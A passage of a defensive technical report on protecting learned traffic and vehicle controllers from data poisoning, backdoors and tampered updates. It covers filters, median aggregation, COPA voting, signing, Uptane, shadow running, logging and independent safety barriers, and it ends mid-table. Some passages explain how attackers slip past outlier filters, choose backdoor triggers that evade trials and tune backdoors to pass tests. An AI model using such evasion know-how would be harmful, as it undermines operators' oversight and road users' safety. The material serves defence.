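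A road agency that retrains on the same day each month, using the latest few weeks of data, gives an attacker a similar opportunity. The agency could vary the date, or hold back new records for a month in the hope that a maintenance visit exposes any tampering. Holding back records, however, means the model learns about real changes in traffic a month late.

### Filtering out unusual records

Filters check the content of records for signs of poisoning. The NSA recommends anomaly detection and other data cleaning before every training run. A common rule is to delete any record more than three standard deviations from the mean.

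Suppose the true count in the detector example is always 27. If the attacker falsifies one day out of 20, the false count of 18 is 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the rule deletes it. If they falsify two days, the false counts are exactly three standard deviations from the mean, and the rule keeps them. With ten false days, each false count is only one standard deviation from the mean. The false records move the mean towards themselves and increase the spread, so the rule catches only the attack that would have done the least harm. Real counts vary from day to day, which would make the false ones harder to detect.

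The agency could avoid this by comparing new records with those from an earlier period it trusts, but it would then have to distinguish poisoning from drift. The guide's rule of thumb is that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This seems a weak test for traffic, since a closed bridge can change every count overnight, and a patient attacker could hide one more vehicle every few days, up to nine.

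Filters can also remove true records of rare events, such as an evacuation or a crowd leaving a stadium. The policy would then have no examples of the situations where its decisions matter most. The guide says suspicious data should not be stored. Suspicious traffic logs would be better quarantined outside the training store, where an engineer could check them against roadworks notices and incident reports.

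Adding clean records can also dilute the effect of poisoned ones. If the demand estimator averaged 60 days instead of 20, the same ten false days would lower the estimate by 1.5 vehicles rather than 4.5, though the estimator would also adapt more slowly to real changes. NSA recommends adding clean data when the poisoned examples are few. This may work less well against backdoors, because Souly, Rando and colleagues found that larger training sets for language models hardly raised the number of poisoned documents needed to plant one.

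### Means, medians and bad updates

Robust learning methods limit the influence of any bad data that remains. In federated learning, one participant can badly distort an average. If nine junctions report that a weight should go up by 1 and a tenth reports 21, the mean is 3. The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, is 1 however large the tenth value is.

A median fails completely once attackers supply more than half of the values. In the detector example, with nine false days out of 20, the median count is still 27, while the mean falls to about 23. With ten false days both are 22.5, and with eleven the median drops to 18 while the mean is still about 22. Attackers may not need to compromise many participants, because one car can outvote ten honest ones if the server lets it join under eleven identities.

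A minority of attackers can also shift the median when honest participants disagree. Suppose seven honest junctions send −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, whose median is 0. If three compromised junctions each send 3 as well, the median rises to 1.5. An outlier filter would not flag these values, because an honest junction also sent 3. The attackers can repeat this in every round of training.

When a model has many weights, taking the median for each one separately can also discard useful updates. Suppose three junctions propose changes of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to three weights. The median for each weight is 0, so the model does not change at all, although every junction proposed a change. The median can also exclude correct updates from honest junctions with unusual traffic. The tenth junction in the first example might be next to a ferry terminal, and 21 might be the right update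 for it.

More elaborate methods can also fail, as happened in simulated-highway tests by Zhang, Fang and colleagues when an attack adapted to the defence. Privacy measures can make filtering even harder. NSA recommends combining federated learning with secure multi-party computation, which lets participants calculate a joint result without revealing their own data. But if the server has access only to the total of the participants' updates, it can't remove the extreme ones.

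### A vote among separately trained policies

The guide also recommends ensembles, in which several models decide together, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. But if all the models train on the same log, the poisoned data may affect them all. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains each model on different data, which makes it possible to prove how much poisoning a decision can withstand.

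COPA is designed for offline RL. The recorded dataset consists of trajectories, each a sequence of observations, actions and rewards. A hash of each trajectory's contents assigns it to one of, say, 50 parts, so adding or deleting one trajectory does not move any of the others. The designers train a separate policy on each part. When the system is running, all 50 policies vote on what to do given the current observation, and the system takes the action with the most votes.

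Suppose 34 policies vote for the eastern phase and 16 for the northern one. Adding or deleting one trajectory changes only one part of the data and therefore at most one vote. In the worst case, eight such changes move eight votes and leave the eastern phase ahead by 26 to 24. A ninth produces a 25–25 tie, and a fixed rule then decides which phase wins. In general, the number of changes that cannot overturn a decision is

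$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ is the number of votes for the winner, $n_2$ is the number for its strongest rival, and $t$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if it would not. The brackets mean rounding down. For a vote of 34 to 16, $K$ is therefore 8 or 9. If the other 16 votes were split 9 to 7 between two phases, $K$ would rise to 12.

Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the attacker deletes one and adds another that may belong to a different part. Eight changes could therefore mean only four replaced trajectories. The proof also shows only that this amount of poisoning could not have changed the choice of the eastern phase, not that the choice was good.

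### What COPA achieved and what it cost

Wu and colleagues tested COPA on two Atari games, Freeway (crossing a busy road) and Breakout (returning a ball with a paddle), and on Highway, a simulator in which the policy drives a car among other vehicles. The results below are for 50 policies trained with DQN, a standard RL method.

| Environment | Average changes tolerated per decision | Score with ordinary training | Score with 50 policies voting |
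|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Breakout | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Highway | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |

Voting barely lowered scores in Highway and lowered them slightly in Freeway. The drop in Breakout is harder to judge because scores under ordinary training varied greatly between runs. Voting also tolerated the fewest changes in Breakout. The paddle has to change direction often, and the policies seem to disagree more when the right action changes quickly.

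The tolerated changes are tiny compared with the size of the datasets. In Freeway, the largest number tolerated for any decision was about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories, whereas the attacks on control tasks described earlier poisoned between 1% and 20% of the data. Training more policies would help, but the number of tolerated changes can never exceed half the number of policies. To withstand changes equal to 1% of the Freeway dataset, a designer would need at least 2,438 policies, each trained on about 50 trajectories. An attack that exceeds the tolerance may still fail, but this is not guaranteed.

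Wu and colleagues also tried counting votes over several recent moments, which can help when the policies disagree. In one example, six policies split 3–3 on the current decision, so a single change could overturn it. Over the last seven moments, the votes were 36 to 6, and the decision could withstand two changes. This method suits tasks in which the right action seldom changes. In Highway, however, voting over four moments cut the score to 13.4 because the car reacted too slowly. The method would also work poorly at a busy junction, where the Cologne controller changed phase at 82% of its decisions.

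Running fifty policies takes longer than running one. With a voting window whose length adjusts automatically, an episode of up to 1,000 decisions took 79 seconds in Freeway and 108 in Breakout, compared with 2 to 3 seconds for a single policy. This is roughly a tenth of a second per decision, which is negligible for a junction controller that updates every ten seconds but could matter a great deal in a car.

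COPA can also calculate the lowest total reward that a poisoned policy could earn, by following every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause. But the calculation assumes that every episode begins in the same state and that the environment always responds to an action in the same way, neither of which is true of real traffic. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier certification for applying only to specific, repeatable trajectories, and finds that much of the theoretical work on robust offline RL gives bounds of limited practical use.

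### Could it work for traffic signals?

Highway was the closest of COPA's tests to transport control, and none of them included a traffic signal. COPA builds on a method that uses the same kind of vote for classifiers, and that method has been applied to a dataset of German traffic signs. According to Wu and colleagues, it could guarantee a result even if 20 images, or 0.05% of the data, were changed.

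A junction suits COPA in one respect, because it has only a short list of phases to vote on. But its log is a continuous stream, so an engineer would have to decide what counts as a trajectory. If each trajectory lasts an hour, a 30-day month gives 720 of them, or about 14 for each of 50 policies. Falsifying eight of those hours, just over 1% of the month, would count as eight deletions and eight additions, for a total of 16 changes, about twice what the 34–16 vote can withstand.

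The engineer could improve this by using each hour's date and time, instead of its contents, to assign it to a part. A falsified hour would then stay in the same part as the true hour it replaced, so eight false hours could change at most eight votes. This works only if attackers cannot alter the timestamps or insert extra hours, which a well-kept append-only log would help prevent. In a network of 50 similar junctions, the engineer could instead train one policy on each junction's data, so that an intruder who controlled everything recorded at one junction would control one vote. However, each policy would have learned from only one street layout and might do worse elsewhere.

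When a controller is retrained on its own log, the votes cannot correct a mistake that has spread through that log. COPA's proof covers a fixed dataset in which the attacker has changed a limited number of trajectories. In the demand-estimator example, one mistake affected all the later records, even after the attacker had left. If those records were split into 50 parts, all 50 policies would be trained on data affected by the same mistake.

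### Limiting what false rewards can teach

The mathematical test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues could help designers identify, before training starts, which policies an attacker would find hard to teach a controller by falsifying rewards. For these policies, the amount of tampering needed grows in proportion to the number of training episodes.

An attacker rarely needs the controller to learn one exact policy. Someone who wants to deprive an eastern road of green time may accept any phase that leaves it on red. One version of the test therefore takes a set of harmful actions for each situation and checks whether the attacker could teach any policy made from them. This works only if all these policies lead to the same situations. Otherwise, the designer has to test them one at a time.

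A designer could use the results to choose how the learner represents rewards, but robustness gained this way also limits what the learner can learn. In the earlier example, no attacker could make the straight-line learner choose 20 seconds of green, but it also could not learn to choose 20 seconds if that were the best setting.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

An agency that buys a trained model may never see the training data, so it has to examine the model itself. One approach is to search for a trigger, a small change to the input that switches many different decisions to the same action.

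Testing every possible trigger is feasible if the triggers are small. Suppose a tester allows ten values for each of the sixteen numbers that the Cologne controller receives. There are 12,000 ways to set two of them. Trying each on 1,000 ordinary observations takes 12 million decisions, or 12 seconds at a million decisions a second. Testing all triggers that use six of the numbers would take about three months, and trying every combination of all sixteen would take over 300 years. Cleverer search methods can be much faster, but they may miss a trigger.

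The results are also hard to interpret. An image classifier that reads every road sign as a speed limit when a small sticker is present is clearly faulty, but a signal controller that gives most of its greens to the north when two queue counts are large may be working perfectly. The trigger in *Stop-and-Go*, the attack on an automated car described earlier, was an ordinary combination of two speeds and a gap, and detection methods designed for image classifiers failed against it. Wu and colleagues likewise note that defences developed for classifiers have proved ineffective when applied directly to RL.

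Testers can look for dangerous actions without having to recognise a trigger. In *Stop-and-Go*, the altered controller accelerated when it was about 2 metres behind a slower car, which is wrong whether or not anyone planted that behaviour. Taking 100 values for each car's speed and for the gap gives a million combinations, which a tester could check in about a second. This might well have exposed the trigger that caused a crash, unless it fell between the tested values. It would be less likely to expose the trigger that caused congestion, because braking a little too much is not obviously wrong in any single case.

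A long trial in ordinary traffic gives only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. If testers see no bad decision among the 259,000 that a junction makes in a month, they can be 95% confident that bad decisions occur less than about once in 86,000, assuming the decisions are independent and the testers would recognise a bad one. But an attacker would choose a trigger that rarely or never appears by chance, then produce it deliberately. An attacker who knows which tests an agency uses can also adjust the backdoor until the model passes them.

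If a test suggested a backdoor, the agency would have to retrain the model, because adding clean data to the store would not repair the one already in use. Provenance records would help to show which data are safe to use.

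## How are model updates secured and monitored?

A supplier has to deliver each new model to the cars or roadside cabinets that will use it. An intruder could replace the model on the way, or the genuine model could perform worse than the old one. A careful supplier therefore records how it built the model, then tests and signs it. Each device checks the signature before installing the file. A few devices run the new model first while engineers monitor it, and the agency withdraws it if the results are bad.

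### Recording what went into a model

A build record links a finished model to everything that produced it. For a controller like the one in Cologne, the record contains hashes of the simulator and the training code, the settings, the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training) and a hash of the final weights. Google (2023) proposed protecting machine-learning models with SLSA, a framework for documenting how software was built.

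A second team can use the record to repeat the training on separate computers. If both teams get the same weights, an intruder on one of the computers probably did not alter them. An exact match may require slower settings, because rounding differences can grow during training. Repeating the training would not reveal poisoned data, because both teams would get the same poisoned model.

A software bill of materials lists the components of a product. CISA said in 2023 that these lists should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has since set out what a bill of materials for AI should contain. The entry for each model should give its producer, version, hash and lineage, meaning any earlier model that the developers adapted. Other parts cover datasets,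 equipment and security measures. The list is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The lineage entry in a bill of materials would help if two suppliers had adapted the same public model and researchers later found a backdoor in it. An agency with both suppliers' bills could find every affected junction in minutes. But a bill of materials only lists the data and does not show whether they are clean.

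### What a signature on a model shows

A model usually consists of several files that have to match. Suppose a new version of the Cologne software divided queue lengths by 20 instead of 40. A queue of 12 vehicles would become 0.6, which the old weights would treat as 24 vehicles. An attacker could cause this error by combining two genuine files from different releases.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format that prevents such mixtures. The signing program hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, so one signature can cover the weights, the settings and even a dataset. The format also works with Sigstore, a signing service that records each signature in a public log, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. If someone used a supplier's identity to sign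 a false model through Sigstore, the supplier could find the entry in the log. IBM already publishes instructions for checking signatures on some of its AI models.

A valid signature shows who released a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the supplier trained it on clean data. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add the sources of training data to the signed information, which would make a poisoned model easier to trace.

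### How Uptane divides the power to sign

If a single key signs every update, whoever steals it can install anything on every device. Uptane, an open standard for updating software in cars and other ground vehicles, avoids this by dividing authority between two servers. The image repository holds the software files, and people sign the descriptions of those files with offline keys, which the server cannot access. The director repository selects which file each computer in each car should install. It must produce these instructions on demand, so it signs them automatically with online keys.

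Each repository has four signing roles.

| Role | What it signs | What this helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all four roles | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each software file | Installation of an altered file |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current Targets lists | Mixtures of incompatible releases |
| Timestamp | The version and hash of the latest Snapshot | Hiding a new release from the car |

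The main update computer in the car checks the signatures from both repositories and confirms that both repositories describe the same file. It then compares the file's hash with the signed one. After installation, each computer sends back a signed report of what it is running. Some small computers check only the director's list of files and depend on the main computer for the other checks.

Important roles can require several keys. Uptane's *Best Practices* suggests that at least five of eight administrators sign any change to the Root list. A thief with one key could not change the list, and the administrators could still change it if three of them lost their keys.

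| What the attacker has stolen | What they can do | What still protects the car |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight Root keys | Nothing with that key alone | Four more administrators would have to sign |
| The director's online keys | Choose unsuitable combinations of genuine files | The image repository has not approved any malicious file |
| One supplier's signing key | Sign a malicious file for that supplier's equipment | The file still has to get into the image repository, and the director has to select it |
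| The key of one computer in a car | Send false reports about its software | The key cannot sign software |
| Control of both repositories and the keys to sign files | Install malicious software | Nothing in the design, which assumes that an attacker controls only one repository |

Uptane warns that theft of the manufacturer's own image-repository keys could put all vehicles at risk. The Root administrators can revoke stolen keys and issue new ones, but Uptane also advises manufacturers to consider updating the affected cars manually at a dealership. If an attacker has already changed a car's software, the car's own report that it is now clean is unreliable.

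Uptane was designed for vehicles, but a road agency could divide authority over its signals similarly. The supplier would sign each model with an offline key, and the agency would run the director that assigns models to junctions. An intruder who compromised only one organisation could not install a false model. However, the standard explicitly excludes attacks on the supplier's build system and malicious software inside a trusted package, so it would still deliver a model that was poisoned before it was signed.

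### Keeping old versions out

A signature on an old release usually stays valid after researchers find a flaw in the software. An attacker could therefore mount a rollback attack, for example by sending a junction's controller version 12, which has a known flaw, instead of version 14, which fixed it.

Uptane uses two numbers to guard against attackers reinstalling old software. Every signed list has a version number, and a device rejects any list with a lower number than the last it accepted. An attacker with the director's keys could get around this by signing a new list that names an old file, so each software file can also have a release counter, which must match in the director and image repositories. The attacker cannot change the counter in the image repository without its offline keys, so the device rejects the old file. The standard recommends release counters but does not require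 them, so a buyer should ask whether a product has them.

An attacker could also hide a new version by repeating yesterday's message that no update is available. To limit this, every signed list has an expiry date. Uptane suggests about a day for the director's Timestamp list and a year for its Root list. Once the Timestamp has expired, a device with a correct clock can detect that its information is out of date. It still has the old software, so someone has to respond to the warning.

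These protections also make it harder to withdraw a bad update. Suppose version 14 causes long queues and the agency wants version 13 back. If version 14 has a higher release counter, the junctions will reject version 13. One solution in the *Best Practices* is to raise the counter only when devices must never return to an earlier release, for example because it has a serious vulnerability. Versions 12 and 13, with the same counter, could then replace each other freely, but returning from 14 to 13 would require people with offline keys to approve the old file again under a higher counter.

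That would also restore the vulnerability. If the vulnerability was in the surrounding software, it would be better to create a version 15 that combines the repaired software with the weights from version 13. The supplier should test this combination before anyone needs it, because those weights have never run with that software.

### Letting the new model decide without acting

CISA advises testing AI first on equipment built for the purpose, then on more realistic systems that include physical hardware, and only then in live operation. In shadow running, which fits between the last two steps, the new model receives live data and makes decisions, but the old model still controls the traffic. The Nashville team did this when it tested its policy on live radar data with the output disconnected from the speed signs.

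A shadow run can expose missing inputs, slow decisions and requests for phases that a junction does not have. It also shows where the old and new models' decisions differ. If they differ 5% of the time, a junction like Cologne's would produce about 13,000 differences in a 30-day month. Engineers could start with cases in which the new model gave a high probability to a phase that the old one rated very unlikely.

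However, a shadow run cannot show how well the new model controls traffic. If the new model would keep the northern road green but the old model switches to the eastern one, the measurements both receive ten seconds later reflect the old model's choice. A queue that the new model would slowly build up over half an hour therefore never forms, and only a simulation or a real trial can reveal it.

Shadow running is also weak against backdoors. Suppose a trigger occurs by chance once in 1,000 hours on average, and each occurrence is independent of the others. The probability that it never appears during a trial of $T$ hours is

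$$P(\text{missed}) = e^{-T/1000}$$

The chance that a 30-day trial (720 hours) misses the trigger is $e^{-0.72}$, or about 49%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 hours, or four months. Running the trial at ten similar junctions for 30 days would reduce it to less than 0.1%, if the trigger were equally likely at each of them.

An attacker can avoid this by choosing a trigger that never occurs by chance, so the probability of missing it is 1 however long the trial lasts. Average performance would not reveal the backdoor either, as Wang and colleagues showed with a backdoored car controller.

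### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the harm from faults that earlier tests missed. Uptane recommends installing each update on reserved vehicles before releasing it to the public. A road agency with 200 junctions might update two junctions, then 20, then the rest. If a bad model added 30 hours of driver delay per junction per day and staff took three days to notice, releasing it to all 200 junctions would cause 18,000 hours of delay, compared with 180 hours if it had been released to only two.

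Operators can also compare the updated junctions with similar ones that have not yet received the update. Suppose the average wait rises from 30 to 36 seconds at the updated junctions and from 30 to 35 at the others. The new model probably explains about one second of the increase, and something else, such as the start of the school term, explains the other five. The comparison junctions should not be next to updated ones, because a queue caused by the new model could spread to them.

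Staged release does little to stop a backdoor attack if the attacker can produce the trigger at will, because they can wait until all 200 junctions have the model.

### What to log, and how to tell drift from an attack

CISA recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components and recording the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. For a junction, a useful record would include the sixteen inputs, the probability the policy gave to each phase, the phase it requested, the phase the lamps showed and the hash of the model. That takes roughly 150 bytes per decision, or about 1.3 megabytes a day, so there is little reason to keep only averages.

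Engineers can use these records to check whether the approved model is the one running. They run the logged inputs through a stored copy of that model and compare its probabilities with the logged ones. If the two differ by more than small rounding differences, someone may have replaced the weights after installation. An intruder who controlled the junction's computer could write a false log, so it helps if another machine records the lamps and the traffic.

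Drift and attacks can both make waiting times rise slowly over several weeks. Comparing different parts of the log can narrow down the cause.

| What the logs show | Innocent explanation | Possible attack | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle reports show longer queues, but road loops count no extra traffic | More cars now have radios, or a loop is faulty | False reports from vehicles | Watch the queue on camera |
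| Reports and loops both show more traffic | Demand has grown, or a nearby road is closed | An intruder has altered both sources | Check roadworks notices and neighbouring junctions |
| The same inputs now lead to different decisions | An engineer installed an update without recording it | Someone has replaced the model | Compare the model's hash with the approved one |
| The lamps do not show the requested phase | The cabinet is enforcing a minimum green time | Someone is altering commands on the way to the cabinet | Compare the cabinet's own log with its rules |
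| Decisions are poor only in rare situations | Training did not include them | The situations contain a trigger | Give the same inputs to an older model |

These comparisons can suggest a cause but can't prove it. A false-data attack also creates real queues, so after an hour even accurate detectors report unusual traffic. Engineers who mistake this for drift might retrain the controller on the affected data and make the harm permanent. They should look for the cause before retraining. If service is already poor, they can restore an earlier approved model in the meantime.

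Engineers should monitor waiting times separately for each approach to a junction, because an attack like the one in Cologne delays some approaches much more than others. CISA also advises setting thresholds in advance for when the AI should give up control, so that nobody has to invent a rule during an incident.

### Models that never stop learning

Most of this process assumes that a model's weights stay the same until engineers release a new file. A controller that keeps learning while it runs changes its own weights, so its signature from Monday no longer matches on Tuesday, even if nobody has attacked it. After a few weeks, 100 junctions that started with the same model would have 100 different ones, and engineers could infer little about the others from tests on one.

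Continuous learning also leaves less time to find poisoned data. With fixed versions, engineers may have weeks to delete a false record before a training run uses it, whereas a model that learns continuously might adjust its weights to that record within seconds. However, a continuously learning model can adapt to a bridge closure the same day, while a fixed model might manage the changed traffic poorly for a month.

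CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates control logic, CISA recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or points at which a person must intervene. For example, a threshold could limit how many decisions the controller changes on a fixed set of 1,000 recorded traffic situations. A sudden attack would exceed a limit of 10 changed decisions per day, but a slow one could still change 300 in a month. Engineers could also allow at most 50 decisions to differ from those of the last version they approved, but then the controller could not fully adapt to a lasting change in traffic until they approved a new version.

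Rolling back a controller that learns continuously requires a copy of its weights from before the attack. Daily copies of weights as small as Cologne's would take up only about 8 megabytes a year, but it is hard to find out when the attack began. If engineers choose a copy that is too recent, they keep some of the poison, and if they go back too far, they lose weeks of genuine learning.

An agency can get many of the benefits without these problems by letting a copy of the model learn on a separate computer, where it does not control any lights. Every few weeks, engineers freeze, test and sign the copy, then release it like any other version. This also makes clear which changes need approval under rules such as UN Regulation No. 156 and the EU's AI Act.

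### How long to wait before updating

Testing takes time, and the old version's faults remain in place until it ends. Suppose that each day of waiting costs $a$ hours of driver delay. Releasing the update untested would cause an expected $B$ hours of delay from undiscovered faults, and testing shrinks this over a typical time of $\tau$ days. The expected cost of waiting $t$ days is then

$$C(t) = a\,t + B\,e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } t = \tau \ln\frac{B}{a\tau}$$

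or at zero if that number is negative. With invented values of $a$ = 100, $B$ = 10,000 and $\tau$ = 10 days, the best wait is about 23 days. If attackers begin to exploit the old fault and the daily cost rises to 1,000 hours, the best wait falls to zero.

An agency will seldom know these numbers, but the formula shows why the right testing period varies between updates. An update expected to shorten queues slightly can wait for a long trial, but a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using should go out quickly, still signed and preferably to a few junctions first. Testing hardly reduces the risk of a well-hidden backdoor, so that risk gives little reason to extend a trial.

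Separating the model from the software around it makes quick repairs safer. If the flaw is in the program that receives vehicle messages, the supplier can repair that program without changing the weights, so engineers have only a small change to test. Agencies also need to know what an update repairs, or they have no reason to install it quickly. The vendor in the Michigan case, for example, left a fix out of its notes.

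## What keeps traffic safe when the controller is compromised?

Signing, testing and staged release reduce the chance that a bad model reaches a junction, but a well-hidden backdoor could pass all three. Agencies therefore need protections that work whatever the model outputs. The most important one at a junction is the conflict monitor in the signal cabinet, the kind of device that limited the Michigan attack.

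### A check small enough to verify

A conflict monitor measures the voltage on the wires that feed the lamps instead of relying on the controller's reported state, so it still works when an intruder has taken over the controller's software. A common American type has 16 channels, which make 120 possible pairs, and it sets the lights flashing if a forbidden pair stays green for about half a second. A technician can test all 120 pairs, but no one can check a learned policy this completely.

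The cabinet controller adds timing rules of its own. A minimum green stops the lights from changing too quickly, and clearance times (the yellow, then a short period when every road has red) let vehicles stop or leave the junction. Engineers often calculate the yellow as

$$y = \tau + \frac{v}{2b}$$

where $\tau$ is the driver's reaction time, $v$ the approach speed and $b$ a comfortable rate of braking. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 3 metres per second squared, the yellow should last 3.3 seconds.

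The learned policy only requests phases, so false data or a backdoor cannot shorten the yellow. An intruder who reached the cabinet controller might be able to shorten it. The monitor would still trip on a very short yellow, but its limit is often the same 2.7 seconds for every road. A monitor with that limit would allow a 2.8-second yellow. At 50 km/h, a driver between 39 and 46 metres from the stop line could then neither brake comfortably nor reach the line before the red. The monitor therefore removes most, but not all, of the collision risk from such an intrusion.

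A compromised policy can still waste green time. Suppose the cabinet enforces at least 7 seconds of green, 3 of yellow and 2 of all-red. If the policy changed phase at every opportunity, some road would have a green 58% of the time, compared with 86% if each green lasted 30 seconds. This would reduce the junction's capacity by about a third. Holding one road on red indefinitely would be worse for the drivers on it, so the cabinet also needs a maximum green that applies whenever traffic is waiting on another road.

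Delay is also a safety risk. It can hold up an ambulance, and a queue that reaches back onto a motorway puts stationary cars in front of fast ones.

### Trains, cars and signs

Railways have the strongest equivalent, the interlocking, which clears a signal only after confirming that the points are locked in position, the track ahead is unoccupied and no conflicting route is set. Its sensors are designed to fail safe. In a track circuit, for example, a train's wheels short out a small current between the rails, so a power cut has the same effect as a train and keeps the signal red. A learned traffic manager that made bad decisions could delay trains but not route two into the same section.

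The interlocking protects trains only while staff use it, so an attack that forces a railway into manual working can remove that protection without compromising the interlocking itself. When equipment fails, signallers can authorise a driver to pass a red signal, and the safety of that move then depends on people. Near Bad Aibling in Germany in 2016, a signaller gave this authorisation by mistake and two trains collided head-on, killing 12 people.

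In a car, the nearest equivalent is emergency braking with its own sensor and computer. It could have helped in the *Stop-and-Go* simulation, where a backdoored controller made its car accelerate when it was about 2 metres behind a car travelling roughly 2 metres per second slower. If the car in front had kept its speed, braking at 1 metre per second squared would have been enough to avoid contact, and ordinary brakes can slow a car at several times that rate.

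However, the barrier has to stay switched on. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had attacked the car, but its software did not brake in time despite detecting her 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while that software was driving.

Stopping is also less safe for a car than for a train. On a working railway, signals protect a stopped train from behind, but a car stopped in the fast lane relies on other drivers to avoid it. Steering is even harder to protect, because no simple check can distinguish a false swerve from a necessary one. An independent speed limit at least reduces the harm, since a car held to 30 km/h has 36% of the kinetic energy it would have at 50 km/h.

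| What the model controls | Independent barrier | What an attacker may still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Signal phases | Conflict monitor and cabinet timing rules | Delay, queues, flashing signals |
| The order of trains | Interlocking | Delay, or a switch to riskier manual working |
| A car's speed | Separate emergency braking, speed limiter | Needless braking, some low-speed crashes |
| A car's steering | None that is equally simple | Collisions |
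| Speed-limit signs | Software rules and drivers' own judgement | Late warning of a queue |
| Signal timings broadcast to cars | None at the junction | A false green in a car that trusts the message |

The conflict monitor cannot cover the case in the last row, because it checks only the lamps and not radio messages. An automated car therefore has to confirm a green light with its own camera before it enters a junction.

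### Letting a simple controller overrule a learned one

Engineers can build a similar barrier into software. In the *Simplex* design, a learned controller normally drives, and a short switching program decides whether it or a simple backup is in control. The designers verify only the backup and the switch. The switch must act while the backup can still prevent a crash, so it checks whether the backup could recover if the learned controller now took the worst action it could.

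For a car that follows another, the smallest gap from which recovery is possible is

$$g_{\min} = vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed and $v_f$ the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes that the car accelerates at its maximum, $a$, for the $T$ seconds before the backup's brakes take effect and then slows at $b$, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at $b_f$. If the measured gap falls to $g_{\min}$, the backup takes over.

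The simulated car that Silwal and colleagues deceived was travelling at about 8 metres per second, 18 metres behind another car at the same speed. If $T$ is half a second and $a$, $b$ and $b_f$ are 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the smallest safe gap is 7 metres. It grows to about 9 metres if the deceived car speeds up to 9 metres per second. The deceived car could have closed part of the distance, but the backup would have braked in time to prevent a collision.

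This works only if the switch measures the true gap. A switch that used the car's own compromised sensors would have received the same extra 80 metres, so it needs a separate sensor, and preferably a separate computer. A cautious rule will interrupt the learned controller even when nothing is wrong, such as in dense traffic where people routinely drive closer than $g_{\min}$.

At a junction, the cabinet already prevents most collisions, so the override can focus on limiting delays. It might guarantee every road at least 10 seconds of green in every 90. That rule needs only a clock, so false vehicle reports cannot affect it. With this rule, the false queues in the Cologne simulation would still have lengthened waits on the other three roads, but each road would have had some green in every 90 seconds.

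Some industrial plants need similar limits. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) covers a survey of AI threats to OT by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, recommends rejecting AI commands outside the equipment's limits, flagging unusual commands, capping how fast values can change, and requiring a person to approve changes that affect safety.

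Capping how quickly a controller can change a speed limit can delay a necessary slowdown. If a system could lower the limit by only 10 mph every 30 seconds, going from 70 to 30 mph would take at least 90 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers 2.8 kilometres. Capping only increases would be safer, although an attacker could still slow traffic for no reason.

### Keeping an intruder away from the other junctions

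Besides a barrier at each junction, which limits what an intruder can do there, an agency can segment its network to limit how many junctions the intruder can reach. In Michigan, access through one junction led to all of them. If an agency divides 100 junctions into groups of ten, with a firewall that allows only necessary traffic between each group and the control centre, a break-in at one cabinet exposes ten junctions. The control centre still connects to every group, so it needs the strictest protection.

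The receiver for vehicle messages belongs in its own network segment, because it has to accept data from unknown senders. It can pass on only a fixed set of numbers, such as eight queue lengths between 0 and 45. A malicious message that crashed the receiver would then have no easy route to the signal controller. A false queue length within that range would still get through.

Some data need to travel in only one direction. Engineers can enforce this with a data diode, typically an optical link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. No command can return over that link, even if the software fails or is compromised. The receiver also cannot request lost records, so the sender has to repeat data or add enough redundancy to repair gaps.

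CISA and its partners favour designs that push data out of OT in this way, so that an AI system elsewhere never has persistent access to the control network. This works for sending logs to a training computer. It cannot work for a policy that runs in the cloud and sends signal phases back, which is a good reason to run the policy at the roadside. Signed model updates still need a separate inbound route, which engineers open only for an update.

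An agency can close a route into its control systems only if it knows the route exists. In a survey described by Help Net Security, 26% of organisations with AI operating in their operational technology (OT) said the AI could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. Another 26% did not know whether it could. A typical installation combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and no single supplier documents what the whole system can do.

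### What it costs to fall back

When an agency stops trusting its AI controller, it can switch the junction to a fallback mode, such as fixed timing, vehicle-actuated control from road loops, or an earlier approved model. Flashing lights are the last resort, because drivers then have to take turns and the junction usually carries much less traffic.

Falling back can cause more delay than the attack. In Cologne, the reported wait under fixed timing was longer than under the false-queue attacks, although that baseline may be poor. Let $W_n$ be the average wait with the AI controller and no attack, $W_a$ the wait under attack, and $W_f$ the wait in fallback. If the only concern is delay, falling back is worthwhile when the probability that an attack is under way exceeds

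$$p^* = \frac{W_f - W_n}{W_a - W_n}$$

The table applies this to the waits that Saleh and colleagues simulated and to two invented values for better fallbacks. The normal wait is 5.3 seconds throughout.

| Fallback | Wait in fallback | Wait under attack | Probability of attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing, as reported | 38.9 s | 28.4 s | Above 100%, so never |
| Better fixed plan (invented) | 20 s | 28.4 s | 64% |
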